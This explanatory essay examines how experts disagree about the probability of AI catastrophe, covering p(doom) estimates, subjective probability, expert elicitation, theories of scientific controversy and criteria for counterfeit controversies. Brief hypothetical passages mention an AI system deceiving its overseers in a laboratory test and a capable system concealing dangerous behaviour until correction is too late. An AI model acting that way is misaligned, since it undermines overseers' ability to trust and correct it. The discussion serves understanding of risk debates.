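# Expert disagreement and sustained controversy in the assessment of AI risk

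## What does it mean to say that experts disagree?

Researchers, company heads and investors who work on artificial intelligence (AI) give very different estimates of how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe for humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, collects a dozen estimates. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the chance at 99.9 per cent, while Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, put it below 0.01 per cent.

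Journalists and officials tend to report figures like these by saying that "experts disagree", a phrase that covers more than one situation. A spread of opinion is the range and distribution of a group's answers to one question, whether or not its members have exchanged reasons. A controversy is a disagreement that parties keep up over time, answering one another's arguments. Ten strangers who each fill in a survey can produce a wide spread of opinion without any controversy.

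### Probability as a degree of belief

A weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain can point to thousands of earlier days with similar conditions. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so a figure such as 5 per cent is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person believes that something will happen, given their evidence. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed this view of probability independently, according to Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief*.

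In de Finetti's definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a person's degree of belief in an event is *p* if *p* is the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks an event has a 5 per cent chance would buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if it happens for 5 pence. The definition is harder to apply to catastrophes, because the winner may have little use for the money. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. Some philosophers therefore define degree of belief by the price a person regards as fair, whether or not she ever places the bet.

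The theory does limit what one person may believe. Suppose a researcher assigns a 10 per cent probability to AI killing everyone, 10 per cent to AI leaving humanity alive but permanently powerless, and 15 per cent to one or the other happening. The two outcomes cannot both happen, so the third probability should be 20 per cent. Using tickets that pay £1 if they win, a bettor could sell her one on each outcome for 10 pence, buy one from her on "either" for 15 pence, and keep 5 pence whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and call a person's probabilities coherent when nobody can make a Dutch book against her.

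Coherence requires one person's answers to be consistent with each other, but it doesn't limit how far two people may differ. Orthodox Bayesians, the most permissive school, add only a rule for learning, which is that a person who becomes certain of some evidence *E* should change her probability for *X* to the value she previously gave *X* on the supposition that *E* is true, written P(*X* | *E*). Two people can follow both rules and still disagree widely. Under the learning rule, no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, so a reader should usually take a questionnaire answer of 0 to mean "very small" and not "impossible whatever I may learn".

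Ramsey proposed a stricter test. If someone expects yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, their confidence should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. People whose confidence matches the frequencies in this way are well calibrated. The test works for toadstools and rain, but nobody can apply it directly to a single event that has never occurred. Grey and Segerie add that AI researchers have no standard method for arriving at a probability.

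### What p(doom) refers to

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Grey and Segerie distinguish this from a catastrophic risk, which would harm roughly a tenth of the world's population but from which humanity could eventually recover.

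Many people who quote a p(doom) don't distinguish between the questions it could answer. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (Isaac King, 2024) lists some of the questions they may be answering, including how likely AI is to kill us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The last of these is a conditional probability, which can be much larger than the unconditional one. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving and a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if it does, and sees no danger without it. Her overall probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent, but she could honestly report either 10 or 20 per cent as her p(doom).

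In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published separate estimates for several outcomes. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, of most humans dying within ten years of building powerful AI at 20 per cent, and of humanity irreversibly damaging its future within those ten years at 46 per cent. Grey and Segerie list him at 46 per cent. They point out that the people on their list often specify no timeframe and do not share a definition of doom. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has given two figures for a different reason. His own impression is above 50 per cent, but he lowers it to 10 to 20 per cent to allow for the opinions of others.

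### Median, mean and percentiles

Suppose ten experts each estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and their answers are 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 50 and 50 per cent.

The median is the middle answer or, when the number of answers is even, the value halfway between the middle two. Here both are 5, so the median is 5. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of experts, which is 132 divided by 10, or 13.2. Eight of the ten experts gave a figure below the mean, because the two 50s supply 100 of the 132 points. If those two experts had answered 90 instead, the mean would have risen to 21.2 and the median would have stayed at 5.

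Percentiles, the values at or below which a given share of the answers falls, describe the shape more fully. The 25th percentile here is 1 per cent and the 75th is 10 per cent, so the middle half of the answers lies between those values. The 90th percentile is 50 per cent. A journalist could truthfully write that these experts put the risk at 5 per cent "on average", using the median, or at 13 per cent, using the mean, although no member of the panel answered 13.

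### Three panels, one set of answers

At least three quite different panels could have produced those ten numbers.

The members of the first panel never exchanged reasons. An organiser sent each of them a form to fill in alone, and some did so after a week's thought, others between meetings. One of the two who wrote 50 has a worked-out argument. The other wrote it because she had no idea and the form gave her no way to say so. The same problem arose in *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, where the experts complained that they could tick "very low confidence" but not "I don't know", a distinction they considered very important.

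The members of the second panel agree about AI entirely. The organiser never told them what "catastrophe" meant, and they read the word in five ways, two members to each reading. All ten would accept every line of this table:

| Reading of "AI causes a catastrophe" | Probability that all ten members give it |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies within ten years | 0% (after rounding) |
| Everyone dies by 2100 | 1% |
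| Everyone dies, at any date | 5% |
| Everyone dies or humanity permanently loses control of its future, at any date | 10% |
| AI seriously harms at least a tenth of the world's people, at any date | 50% |

Their answers range from 0 to 50, but they disagree only about what a word means. The flame-retardant study had a milder version of this problem. Its experts had different ideas of what counted as a "policy action", which could have influenced their answers to one of the questionnaires.

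The members of the third panel all understood the question the same way, and they have split into camps. The four who answered 0 or 1 think engineers will find and correct dangerous behaviour in AI systems, as they have with faults in other machines. The four who answered 10 or 50 think a capable enough system could conceal such behaviour until it was too late to correct. Each camp has published its case, a reply to the other camp, and replies to the replies. The two members who answered 5 have read all of it and think both cases are incomplete.

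These panels gave the same ten answers, so no one can tell from the answers, or from any statistic computed from them, which panel gave them. The gap between 10 and 50 does not identify the panel either, because it falls inside one camp on the third panel and reflects a difference of vocabulary on the second. An investigator has to look at the wording of the question, the members' reasons, and whether any members have replied to one another.

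Matching answers can also mislead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, objects in a thread reposted as *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* that people who give the same number may have wildly different beliefs about the risk. Of the two experts at 5 per cent, one might think the risk is 5 per cent whatever governments do. The other might think that present safeguards have a 10 per cent chance of failing, that failure would bring a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that there is no danger otherwise (0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05). If a government proposed to scrap the safeguards, the first expert's estimate would stay at 5 per cent and the second's would rise to 50 per cent. Yudkowsky would rather people stated the risk conditional on what is done about it, or named the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

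### Four sources of difference

*Why do experts disagree?* (Deroover, Knight and colleagues, 2022) draws on published literature and interviews with experts to classify ten causes of expert disagreement, using health and nutrition as examples. Some concern the expert personally, such as competence and financial interest. Laypeople tend to rely on a narrow set of explanations, and many look first to the expert's credibility. Personal causes may explain how someone came to hold a view, but not what the view is about. In the case of AI, four sources of difference matter most to the content of experts' views: the meaning of the question, the facts, the weight given to kinds of evidence, and values.

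The second panel was divided over meaning. Deroover and colleagues write that experts considering a claim of the form "*x* causes *y*" may have different things in mind for *x* or *y*. In their example, *x* is wine, and researchers can disagree about its effects because they disagree about whether studies of alcohol in general are relevant to it. With AI, *x* might be the systems now on sale or far more capable ones that nobody has yet built. A careful definition can quickly remove this kind of difference.

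Experts differ over facts when one knows something another does not, or when nobody knows yet. Deroover and colleagues mention paywalled journals, delays in publishing new data, and businesses with an incentive to withhold their findings. An employee of an AI company may have seen test results that an academic has not. If the company allowed it, sharing the results would narrow this gap.

Two people can also agree on every fact and still weigh the facts differently. Imagine two researchers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. Both then read a report of a laboratory test in which an AI system deceived its overseers. The first thinks such a result is ten times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it is not, so she multiplies her odds by ten, to 10 to 19, or about 34 per cent. The second thinks that contrived tests come out this way in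 either case, so he stays at 5 per cent. They agree on everything in the report, and to settle their disagreement they would have to argue about what laboratory tests are good for. Such differences are likely to be large for AI risk because, as Grey and Segerie observe, the estimates rest heavily on theoretical arguments and on reasoning about events that have never occurred. Someone who gives such arguments little weight has few other reasons to change her initial estimate.

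Experts' values should not affect their probability estimates, but they do. They affect what a person counts as a catastrophe, for instance whether a comfortable life under permanent machine rule would be a severe loss of humanity's prospects. Deroover and colleagues add that an expert's worldview can lead them, often unintentionally, to favour evidence for what they already believe. Values also determine what experts think should be done about a given probability, which can lead to disagreements that more evidence about AI would not by itself settle. Two experts who both put the risk at 5 per cent may disagree completely about whether to halt AI development, because one finds that risk intolerable and the other finds it worth the expected benefits.

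### What a policymaker should do with a divided panel

The right response to the ten answers depends on where they came from. If nobody has examined them, as on the first two panels, the remedy is better elicitation. In the slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, defines expert elicitation as seeking carefully reasoned judgments from experts about something uncertain in their own field. He warns that it is not a cheap alternative to doing the science.

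Asking experts for numbers instead of words removes some of the vagueness. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, note that people interpret phrases such as "very likely" differently, and they tested several formats on 924 participants to see whether any would bring readers closer to the intended meaning. But a number replaces only the "very likely" and leaves "catastrophe" as vague as before. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* therefore requires more of anyone who collects expert probabilities. The organisers must define the question well, choose people with the appropriate expertise, review the evidence, guard against psychological biases such as overconfidence, and record the experts' reasoning. Defining the question well would eliminate the second panel's spread. The first panel's spread might shrink,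 or it might turn out to rest on real differences that nobody had noticed.

Good procedure cannot make up for a lack of relevant knowledge. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, cautions that on some topics no experts know enough to make informed predictions. Anyone who polls people about AI catastrophe has to ask whether it is one of those topics.

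Further polling of the third panel would achieve little, because its members understand the question and know where they differ. A policymaker needs to hear their arguments. Above all, she needs to know which claims the camps dispute and what would follow if either were right, and averaging their answers would hide this. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of how to restore rivers, takes a similar view. It treats large differences between experts as a possible sign of distinct schools of thought, and suggests that decision makers may do better to trace the consequences of each judgment separately than to combine them. A policymaker could similarly look for measures that make sense whether the probability is 1 per cent or 50.

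In a manufactured dispute, people with an interest in delay or publicity keep up the appearance of scientific doubt about a question that researchers are not actually arguing over. Neither remedy suits this case, because polling the participants would report feigned doubt as expert opinion, and a hearing would publicize it. The policymaker has to find out whether the supposed parties contribute to the research and whether other researchers still treat the question as open. She could not detect the problem from the ten answers, since an interested party could produce the same list by choosing half the panel.

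## What turns a spread of opinion into a controversy?

The three panels gave the same ten answers, but only the members of the panel split into camps replied to each other. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher and mathematician, wrote that a controversy is a question on which people hold contrary opinions. By that definition, the first panel was also having a controversy, even though its members never exchanged reasons.

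The philosopher Marcelo Dascal, in *Epistemology, Controversies, and Pragmatics*, objects that Leibniz reduced controversy to a logical relation between opinions. Dascal sees controversy as an activity in which at least two people address each other and each has a real chance to contest what the other says. He excludes Karl Popper's attacks on Plato, Hegel and Marx in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, because none of the three could answer, and also invented dialogues, such as the exchange with John Locke that Leibniz composed for his *New Essays*. A living opponent will raise objections that an author did not anticipate. Dascal credits these unexpected objections with much of what controversies achieve, since they expose confusions and force people to revise their theories.

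In *The Erklären / Verstehen Controversy and the Dynamics of Controversies*, Dascal sets the minimum length of a debate at four turns: a claim, an objection, an answer to the objection, and the objector's response to that answer. A journal article, a critical comment and the author's reply make only three, so readers don't learn whether the critic accepted the reply.

When researchers don't agree on how much information is enough to settle a question, or on what counts as a refutation, they have to argue about that as well as the question itself. Two pictures of science leave little room for controversy because they assume this agreement. According to *Controversy spaces* (Nudler, 2018), Francis Bacon and René Descartes saw science as a game for two players, the inquirer and nature. On this view, if the available information is enough to solve a problem, nobody has grounds to disagree, and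 if it isn't, researchers should collect more instead of quarrelling. *Controversy* (Freudenthal, 1998) describes another picture, in which scientists make bold guesses and then criticise them, but a valid refutation is so clear-cut that it takes no long exchange to deliver.

### Discussion, dispute and controversy

Dascal sorts arguments between live opponents into three ideal types, models that real arguments fit only roughly.

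A discussion is about a well-defined problem in an established field. The parties come to see that somebody has made a mistake, even if they disagree about who. Two economists who get different growth rates from the same data can rerun the calculation, and the discussion ends when they find the error.

A dispute seems to be about one definite point, but neither side accepts that it stems from a mistake. It comes from differences of attitude, feeling or preference, and the two sides share no procedure for settling it. Two neighbours may disagree about whether their town should build houses on its market square, for example. A court or a vote can stop the argument, but it won't change what either neighbour wants, and they will probably clash again over the next planning application. Some people in disputes start to see their opponents' views as symptoms of an illness that calls for therapy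 instead of an answer.

A controversy lies between the two. It starts from a specific problem and spreads to others, and the parties turn out to disagree about methods as well as facts. They have no accepted procedure for settling the matter. They still offer reasons, hoping to tilt the balance in their favour. *Three Kinds Of Polemical Interaction* (2010), a study of Charles Darwin's arguments with three fellow naturalists, includes one of Dascal's charts of the types, abridged here:

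| | Discussion | Controversy | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Truth | Persuasion | Victory |
| Extent | Stays on one issue | Spreads to others | Stays on one issue |
| Procedure | An accepted way to decide | The method is itself in question | None internal to the argument |
| Preferred move | Proof | Argument | Stratagem |
| Ending | Solution | Resolution | Dissolution |

Solving a problem is different from resolving a controversy, although Vallverdú (2005) dismisses the contrast as a rather childish play on words in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, a history of the argument over whether saccharin is toxic. The economists knew before they began what would settle their problem, but people who enter a controversy do not, and they argue partly about what ought to settle it.

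An argument can change type over time, so a label that was right at the start may later be wrong. Dascal explains these changes through presumptions, rules that justify a conclusion until someone gives a good reason to overturn it. Suppose a regulator presumes that any new pesticide is harmful until tests show otherwise. A manufacturer who submits tests is contesting the conclusion for one product but not the rule, which is typical of a discussion. If the manufacturer argues that regulators should have to prove harm, it is contesting the rule, and the discussion has become a controversy. If the regulator then decides that only a dishonest company would argue this, the controversy is turning into a dispute.

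### Continental drift

In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since separated. He wanted to explain, among other things, why similar forms of life occur on continents that are now far apart. His opponents preferred the idea that land bridges had once linked the continents, though they could not explain how the bridges had disappeared. The argument lasted about sixty years, and Dascal uses it to illustrate how controversies develop.

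Most controversies move away from the question they began with. The economists Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, for example, began one series of letters with the corn laws, which restricted grain imports to England, and were soon arguing about interest rates, wages, spending on luxuries and whether an economic theory should allow for more than one cause. In the controversy over continental drift, the first question played no part in the outcome. The decisive evidence came from palaeomagnetism, the study of magnetism preserved in old rocks, rather than from fossils. George Gaylord Simpson, a palaeontologist who had long opposed the theory, wrote in 1971 that he now believed drift had occurred, but that direct fossil evidence for it was still scanty. He was amused that four different explanations of the early spread of marsupials were in circulation, all based on the new theory and none, in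 his view, on a reasonable balance of evidence.

The two sides also attacked each other's assumptions. Simpson had accused the supporters of drift of relying on misidentified fossils and adding up other people's data incorrectly. He also complained that they ignored the possibility that similar forms had evolved separately in different places, an objection that would have stood even if every fossil had been identified correctly. Ricardo went further in his dispute with Malthus. Malthus claimed to know from repeated experience that wages never fall until many people have been out of work for some time. Ricardo denied this, although neither man had reliable statistics, and he thought it more important for a hypothesis to be supported by general reasoning than to fit the facts.

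People in controversies regularly complain that their opponents have misread them. Dascal suggests that this complaint arises from the parties' roles and need not involve bad faith. Each party has set out to defend one theory and attack another. The easiest way to defend a theory is to say that the critic has misdescribed it, and the easiest way to attack one is to criticise a simplified version of it.

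Defining terms won't necessarily settle a controversy. Philosophers have long argued over whether human actions have causes in the way that natural events do, and the two sides understand "cause" and "action" differently. G. H. von Wright, who took part in the argument, doubted that they could settle it by agreeing on terms, because any definition would bring in other contested words, such as "intention" and "reason". Dascal adds that proposing a definition is a move in the controversy, which the other side will probably resist. By contrast, a definition would have ended the second panel's confusion over "catastrophe".

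Finally, nobody could predict where the argument over drift would lead. Plate tectonics, which geologists eventually adopted, keeps Wegener's claim that the continents move but gives a substantially different account of how. To accept it, geologists had to give up the assumption, shared by all the earlier theories, that the earth's crust is uniform, and recognise that continents and ocean floors are made of different materials. Dascal credits the controversy with helping to bring about this change, because it had drawn attention to the fact that nobody, including Wegener, could reasonably explain what moved the continents.

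Controversies can reach unforeseen outcomes of this kind much faster. In the 1830s the geologist Henry De la Beche reported finding fossils typical of the Coal formation in English rocks that he and his colleagues considered far older. If he was right, geologists could no longer rely on fossils to match rocks from one region to another. Rudwick (2016), in *Constructive Controversy and the Growth of Knowledge*, traced the argument through letters and field notebooks, in places day by day. It lasted about eight years, and leading geologists changed their positions repeatedly as they heard new arguments or saw new specimens. They eventually agreed on a period in the earth's history that neither side had originally proposed, the Devonian. Rudwick stresses that this was neither a victory for one side nor a compromise, though the winners of a controversy often describe it as a victory when they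 write its history.

### Who has to take part

In a 1987 chapter, as Vallverdú reports it, the philosopher of science Ernan McMullin reserved the term "scientific controversy" for public disagreements in which substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on each side. He added that a controversy is a historical event, with a place and a date, and not just an abstract relation between evidence and a hypothesis. Teaching texts often turn this into a working rule that a significant part of the community must have worked on the question over a period of time. The rule excludes a lone dissenter whom nobody answers and an exchange of letters that ends within a month.

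How large a "substantial part" has to be depends on who belongs to the community. About a dozen people settled the Devonian question. Rudwick calls them a core-set, a term the sociologist Harry Collins introduced for the small group of researchers actively working on a contested problem. They were a tiny fraction of Europe's naturalists, most of whom had no informed view of the rocks in question. McMullin's requirement therefore makes better sense if one counts only the people working on the problem, not everyone with an opinion about it.

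It is also hard to decide who counts as a participant in a controversy. Vallverdú objects that Dascal's emphasis on dialogue tells us little until we have correctly identified the participants and assessed what they contribute to knowledge. The objection is fair, since two people can reply to each other for decades without either understanding the subject. Vallverdú also finds McMullin's account too narrow. McMullin distinguished controversies over facts, theories and principles from mixed ones that also involve politics or morals. Vallverdú argues that these kinds seldom occur separately in practice, that more sorts of people take part than McMullin allowed for, and that the initiative may come from outside science. In 2001, for example, the actor Christopher Reeve, paralysed since a riding accident, attacked President George W. Bush over limits on stem-cell research and pushed the question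 into public debate.

### How controversies end

McMullin's chapter appeared in a collection about how scientific disputes end. Tom Beauchamp wrote another of its chapters, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), in which he treats closure as an outcome and not as the process that leads to it. He warns that the ordinary word covers both a final resolution and a termination that stops short of the truth. Each man drew up a list of the ways in which a controversy can end, and the lists overlap:

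| What brings the end | McMullin's term | Beauchamp's term |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | Resolution | Sound argument closure |
| Agreement reached some other way | (none) | Consensus closure, negotiation closure |
| Authority or another outside factor | Closure | Procedural closure |
| Loss of interest | Abandonment | Natural death closure |

McMullin uses "closure" more narrowly than usual, since the word normally covers every row. The entries within a row do not always match either. For McMullin, a controversy is resolved when the participants agree on the merits of the case by what they regard as normal scientific standards. Beauchamp's sound argument closure requires their position to be correct. If all the researchers in a field accept a false theory for excellent reasons, they have resolved their controversy on McMullin's terms but have only reached a consensus on Beauchamp's. When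 researchers agree on a prediction about a distant event, nobody can tell whether the prediction is correct until the event happens or fails to happen.

Beauchamp and McMullin also mean different things by authority, though they share a row in the table. Beauchamp meant formal procedures, such as a ruling by a tribunal. McMullin included the authority of the state, but also the pride or laziness of the people involved and the loss of access to publication. A controversy that ended because one side could no longer publish its papers would therefore fit only McMullin's category.

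Dascal thinks both lists suit discussions and disputes better than controversies. Good reasons solve a discussion, and an umpire can stop a dispute. Beauchamp's consensus and negotiation are closer to how controversies end, but Dascal thinks they overemphasize agreement. In his account, a controversy may be resolved because the community acknowledges that one side has accumulated enough weight in its favor, or because a modified position emerges that both sides can accept. It may also be resolved when the parties have only clarified to each other how they differ, which may identify a conceptual problem or redirect research without bringing them closer together.

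An argument can be productive without producing agreement. But a controversy that ended with each side understanding the other better may be hard to distinguish from one that has gone quiet for a year, so someone studying it would have to check whether the parties are still writing replies.

An official verdict does not reliably mark the end of a controversy either. In 1862 the French Academy ruled for Louis Pasteur against Félix Pouchet on whether life can arise spontaneously from lifeless matter, but the controversy went on for many years. The controversy over continental drift ended much more clearly. Almost everyone came to accept that the continents move, and Nudler lists it among the controversies whose outcome can be explained almost entirely by rational standards of evidence. He also maintains that no real controversy is completely free of interests, prestige and power, so this case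 differs from Pasteur's only in degree.

### Six tests

Dascal's marks and McMullin's requirement yield a list that an investigator can apply to a disagreement, including the one over AI catastrophe.

1. The parties share a question. They may argue about how to word it, but if a definition acceptable to everyone would end the disagreement, they have no controversy.
2. An outsider can identify the positions and say who held which at a given date. People may change sides, as the Devonian geologists did.
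3. The parties reply to each other's reasons. The exchange has reached at least four turns, and the replies deal with the arguments as well as the conclusions.
4. The exchange persists beyond its first round, so that each side has to deal with evidence or objections that were not there at the start.
5. The positions have standing in the field. A substantial share of those working on the question think each of them worth answering.
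6. People on each side have some idea of what would end the controversy. They can name findings or arguments that would make them change their minds.

The most important test is whether people reply to each other, because without replies the other tests describe only a spread of opinion among qualified people. The other tests are matters of degree. Persistence, for example, requires no fixed number of years. Georges Cuvier and Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire argued only briefly about whether all animals share one anatomical plan, but they soon came to disagree about how strictly scientists must keep to the data and how freely they may use analogies.

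The test about endings requires only some sign that reasons could move the parties. It excludes disputes, in which each side is sure of being right whatever the other says. Requiring the parties to know in advance what evidence would settle the question would set the test too high. In 1912 no one could have said that magnetism in rocks would decide the question of continental drift, and if both sides had agreed on a decisive measurement in advance, they would have been having what Dascal calls a discussion.

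A long-running discussion could pass all six tests without being a controversy. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to ask whether the parties accept a common procedure for settling the matter. If they do, the sensible next step is to carry out that procedure, and an official can reasonably wait for the result.

### Wide, narrow, argued and silent

None of the tests depends on how far apart the answers are. A disagreement between Charles Darwin and his friend, the botanist Joseph Hooker, shows why. By 1866 both accepted that species arise by natural selection, but they could not agree on how related plants and animals had reached places as far apart as Madeira and the Azores. Edward Forbes had proposed that land once connected these islands. Darwin thought that living things had occasionally been carried across the sea. *Three Kinds Of Polemical Interaction* traces the argument through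 their letters of that summer, in which each man went through the evidence from the islands and answered the other's objections.

Darwin claimed only that occasional transport was by far the more probable explanation. Hooker told him that he leaned towards the same theory but could not accept it as an established truth. Both would presumably have put its probability above 50 per cent. Yet Hooker wrote that the exchange had given him a much clearer idea of the case on both sides. He then presented the question to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Nottingham, which brought the two friends' argument to the wider field.

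The table sets their case beside three others.

| | The parties answer one another | The parties do not answer one another |
|---|---|---|
| Wide spread | Continental drift before the 1970s | Popper against Plato, Hegel and Marx |
| Narrow spread | Darwin and Hooker on island life in 1866 | Geologists today on the Devonian period |

Popper differed enormously from Plato about how people should govern a city, but there was no controversy between them, so a wide spread of opinion is not enough to create a controversy. Darwin and Hooker show that it is not necessary either. The geologists in the last cell have inherited a consensus, and according to Rudwick they have almost completely forgotten that anyone ever argued about it.

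A question can move between cells. The Devonian geologists began in the top left, and their successors ended up in the bottom right, where a survey would show close agreement and no sign of the earlier quarrel. Movement in the opposite direction is more worrying for anyone who relies on the tests.

### Disagreement without a forum

The tests favor people who publish. Someone with a good objection but no journal, invitation or time to write will not appear in any exchange of replies, so an investigator might conclude that the objection does not exist.

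Something like this happened with genetically modified organisms. In Nudler's account, only molecular biologists argued about the risks at first, and they agreed on safety protocols at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Anyone applying the six tests just after the conference would have concluded that the controversy was over. Ecologists then objected that the biologists had relied entirely on laboratory studies and had not considered what the organisms might do in the environment. Once farmers began to plant modified seed on a large scale, companies, campaigners, politicians and the public joined in. Nudler prefers to treat all of this as one controversy whose first stage already contained the elements of the later ones, though that would have been harder to see in 1975 than it is now.

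The better solution is to keep the tests and limit what we infer from a negative result, rather than loosen them. If unspoken objections counted, every question would be in controversy, because somebody could always be disagreeing in private, and we would be back to Leibniz's definition. A disagreement that fails only the test for replies is an unexamined spread. The people who hold the different views, like the member of the first panel who had a worked-out argument but nobody to give it to, may need an occasion to compare their reasons.

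Silence also has several possible causes. The objectors may have been persuaded or lost interest. They may have lost access to publication, which McMullin recognised as one way a controversy can stop. Or they may have published and received no answer because specialists did not take the claim seriously, which Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, calls implicit rejection. An investigator can usually find out which happened by asking the people who have not replied, including those in neighbouring fields, who in 1975 would have been the ecologists.

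## How can a live controversy be told from a manufactured or finished one?

A public dispute can continue long after specialists have stopped arguing about the question, or even if they never argued about it. Officials who mistake such a dispute for an open scientific question may postpone a decision while they wait for researchers to settle it. Weinel, a sociologist at Cardiff University, calls these disputes counterfeit scientific controversies and proposed four criteria for recognising them. He wanted officials to be able to use the criteria while a decision was still pending.

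### Kiwi fruit and lung cancer

Weinel imagines waking up convinced that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer, perhaps because people inhale fibres from the skin. He sends out a press release, newspapers report it, kiwi eaters with lung cancer come forward, and worried citizens campaign for a ban. Cancer researchers deny the claim, but the argument goes on. Weinel thinks a government should neither ban the fruit nor appoint a commission, because anyone can invent a risk and no country could afford to investigate them all.

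Weinel's first criterion is conceptual continuity with science. People who make a claim should be trying to fit it into existing science, changing only as much as they need to. A revolutionary theory can meet this criterion, but a claim based on magic or divination cannot. In 2000, for example, South Africa's health minister sent provincial health departments a book chapter claiming that the Illuminati, aliens and the CIA had developed HIV and spread it through smallpox vaccines. Weinel suspects that the kiwi claim would fail here too, because it is so outlandish. That seems harsh, since inhaled asbestos fibres do cause lung cancer. An official could easily mistake a claim that only sounds silly for one that breaks with science.

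The second criterion is the expertise of the originator, the person who starts the controversy. Weinel looks for tacit knowledge, the understanding that specialists rarely write down, and does not require a degree. People usually acquire this knowledge by spending time with experts, but they can also gain it through long practice, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers did whose hills received fallout from Chernobyl. Someone who had known many workers in the kiwi trade and seen many of them die of lung cancer would be a more credible originator than someone with only a hunch.

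Third, someone must have done constitutive work, meaning theory, experiment or systematic observation that counts as a contribution to knowledge, and the imaginary kiwi campaigner has done none. Weinel adapts the idea from a 1979 study of the paranormal by the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, who separated such work from the other things scientists do to advance their views. Constitutive work usually takes the form of a peer-reviewed paper, but people without qualifications can also do it outside official institutions.

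The fourth criterion, explicit argument, also comes from Collins and Pinch. They distinguished explicit rejection, in which scientists openly argue against a claim, from implicit rejection, in which they ignore it. Weinel prefers "explicit argument" to "explicit rejection" because a controversy may contain more than rejections. Specialists may ignore a claim because they have already debated and dismissed it, or because they never took it seriously enough to answer. Either way the claim fails this criterion, though new discoveries or a new reading of old evidence could restart the argument.

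Weinel considers a controversy counterfeit if it fails any one of the criteria, and he says policymakers should then ignore it. He allows that the claim behind it may still be true, and that future research might, for example, find a link between kiwi fruit and cancer.

### Three disputes that failed

In 1992 the physicist Joseph Weber was lobbying members of the US Congress not to fund LIGO, an observatory that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and use lasers to detect gravitational waves. Weber claimed that an earlier kind of detector he had invented, a bar kept at room temperature, was just as sensitive. He had a respectable case on paper, having published new calculations of the bars' sensitivity in 1984. When a supernova appeared in 1987, the only two detectors running were room-temperature bars, one in Maryland and one in Italy, and their teams reported twelve coincidences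 between their data and the supernova's emissions. *Physical Review* rejected their paper, but an Italian journal published it. In 1992 Leonid Grischuk published a refutation of Weber's claims in *Physical Review D*.

A congressional aide who looked up these papers would have found a theory, an observation supporting it and a new objection, all in academic journals. But Weinel, drawing on Collins's history of the field, reports that physicists had already debated the matter at conferences in the 1980s and that almost all of them had decided Weber was wrong. They had not published this conclusion because it had no practical consequences until Weber went to Congress. Grischuk wrote his paper mainly to give LIGO's supporters something to cite. Weber was an expert and had done the work, so his case fails only the fourth criterion. LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, seven years after Weinel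 published his assessment.

The case complicates the fourth criterion, which Weinel would have officials check through an expert's overview of the literature or a systematic review. A review of journals alone would have missed the conference arguments and might have treated Grischuk's paper as evidence that the question was still open. The physicists did reply to Weber, but their reply was meant for readers outside physics, so anyone who looks for replies as a sign of controversy also has to ask who the replies are for.

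Andrew Wakefield's claims about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine fail the third criterion because his research did not support them. In 1998 Wakefield, a gastroenterologist at the Royal Free Hospital in London, suggested at a press conference and in a video news release that the vaccine might cause autism. He and his colleagues had just published a paper in *The Lancet* on 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. The parents of eight reported that behavioural changes had begun within two weeks of vaccination, but the team wrote that they had not proved an association between the vaccine and the syndrome. Weinel accepts that Wakefield knew enough about the subject to speak on it, partly because he had worked with specialists in children's medicine. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, but Weinel's argument holds even if every result in it is taken at face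 value.

To apply the third criterion, an official therefore has to ask whether the research supports the public claim, and the answer will not always be in the paper. Asking only whether research existed would not have excluded Wakefield, who had done some.

The third case concerns AZT, a drug that reduces the chance of a pregnant woman passing HIV to her baby. Regulators in many countries, including South Africa, had approved it for this use. In October 1999 President Thabo Mbeki told the second chamber of South Africa's parliament that a large scientific literature described the drug as dangerously toxic, and he urged members to read it on the internet. Mbeki had no training in pharmacology. His interest began with a manuscript by a lawyer, Anthony Brink, who told Weinel he had written only about AZT's risks. A South African scientist told Weinel that Mbeki briefly consulted a group of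 medical researchers but kept in touch only with those who thought the drug too toxic to use. Weinel concludes that Mbeki had read papers without acquiring a specialist's sense of which ones mattered, and so failed the second criterion.

Weinel also searched for scientists who shared Mbeki's view. He found one peer-reviewed paper that clearly stated that AZT's risks outweighed its benefits, published in November 1999, after the speech. This finding seems more important than Mbeki's lack of training. If toxicologists had been evenly split over AZT, the controversy would have been real, and a president with no expertise could still have reported it accurately.

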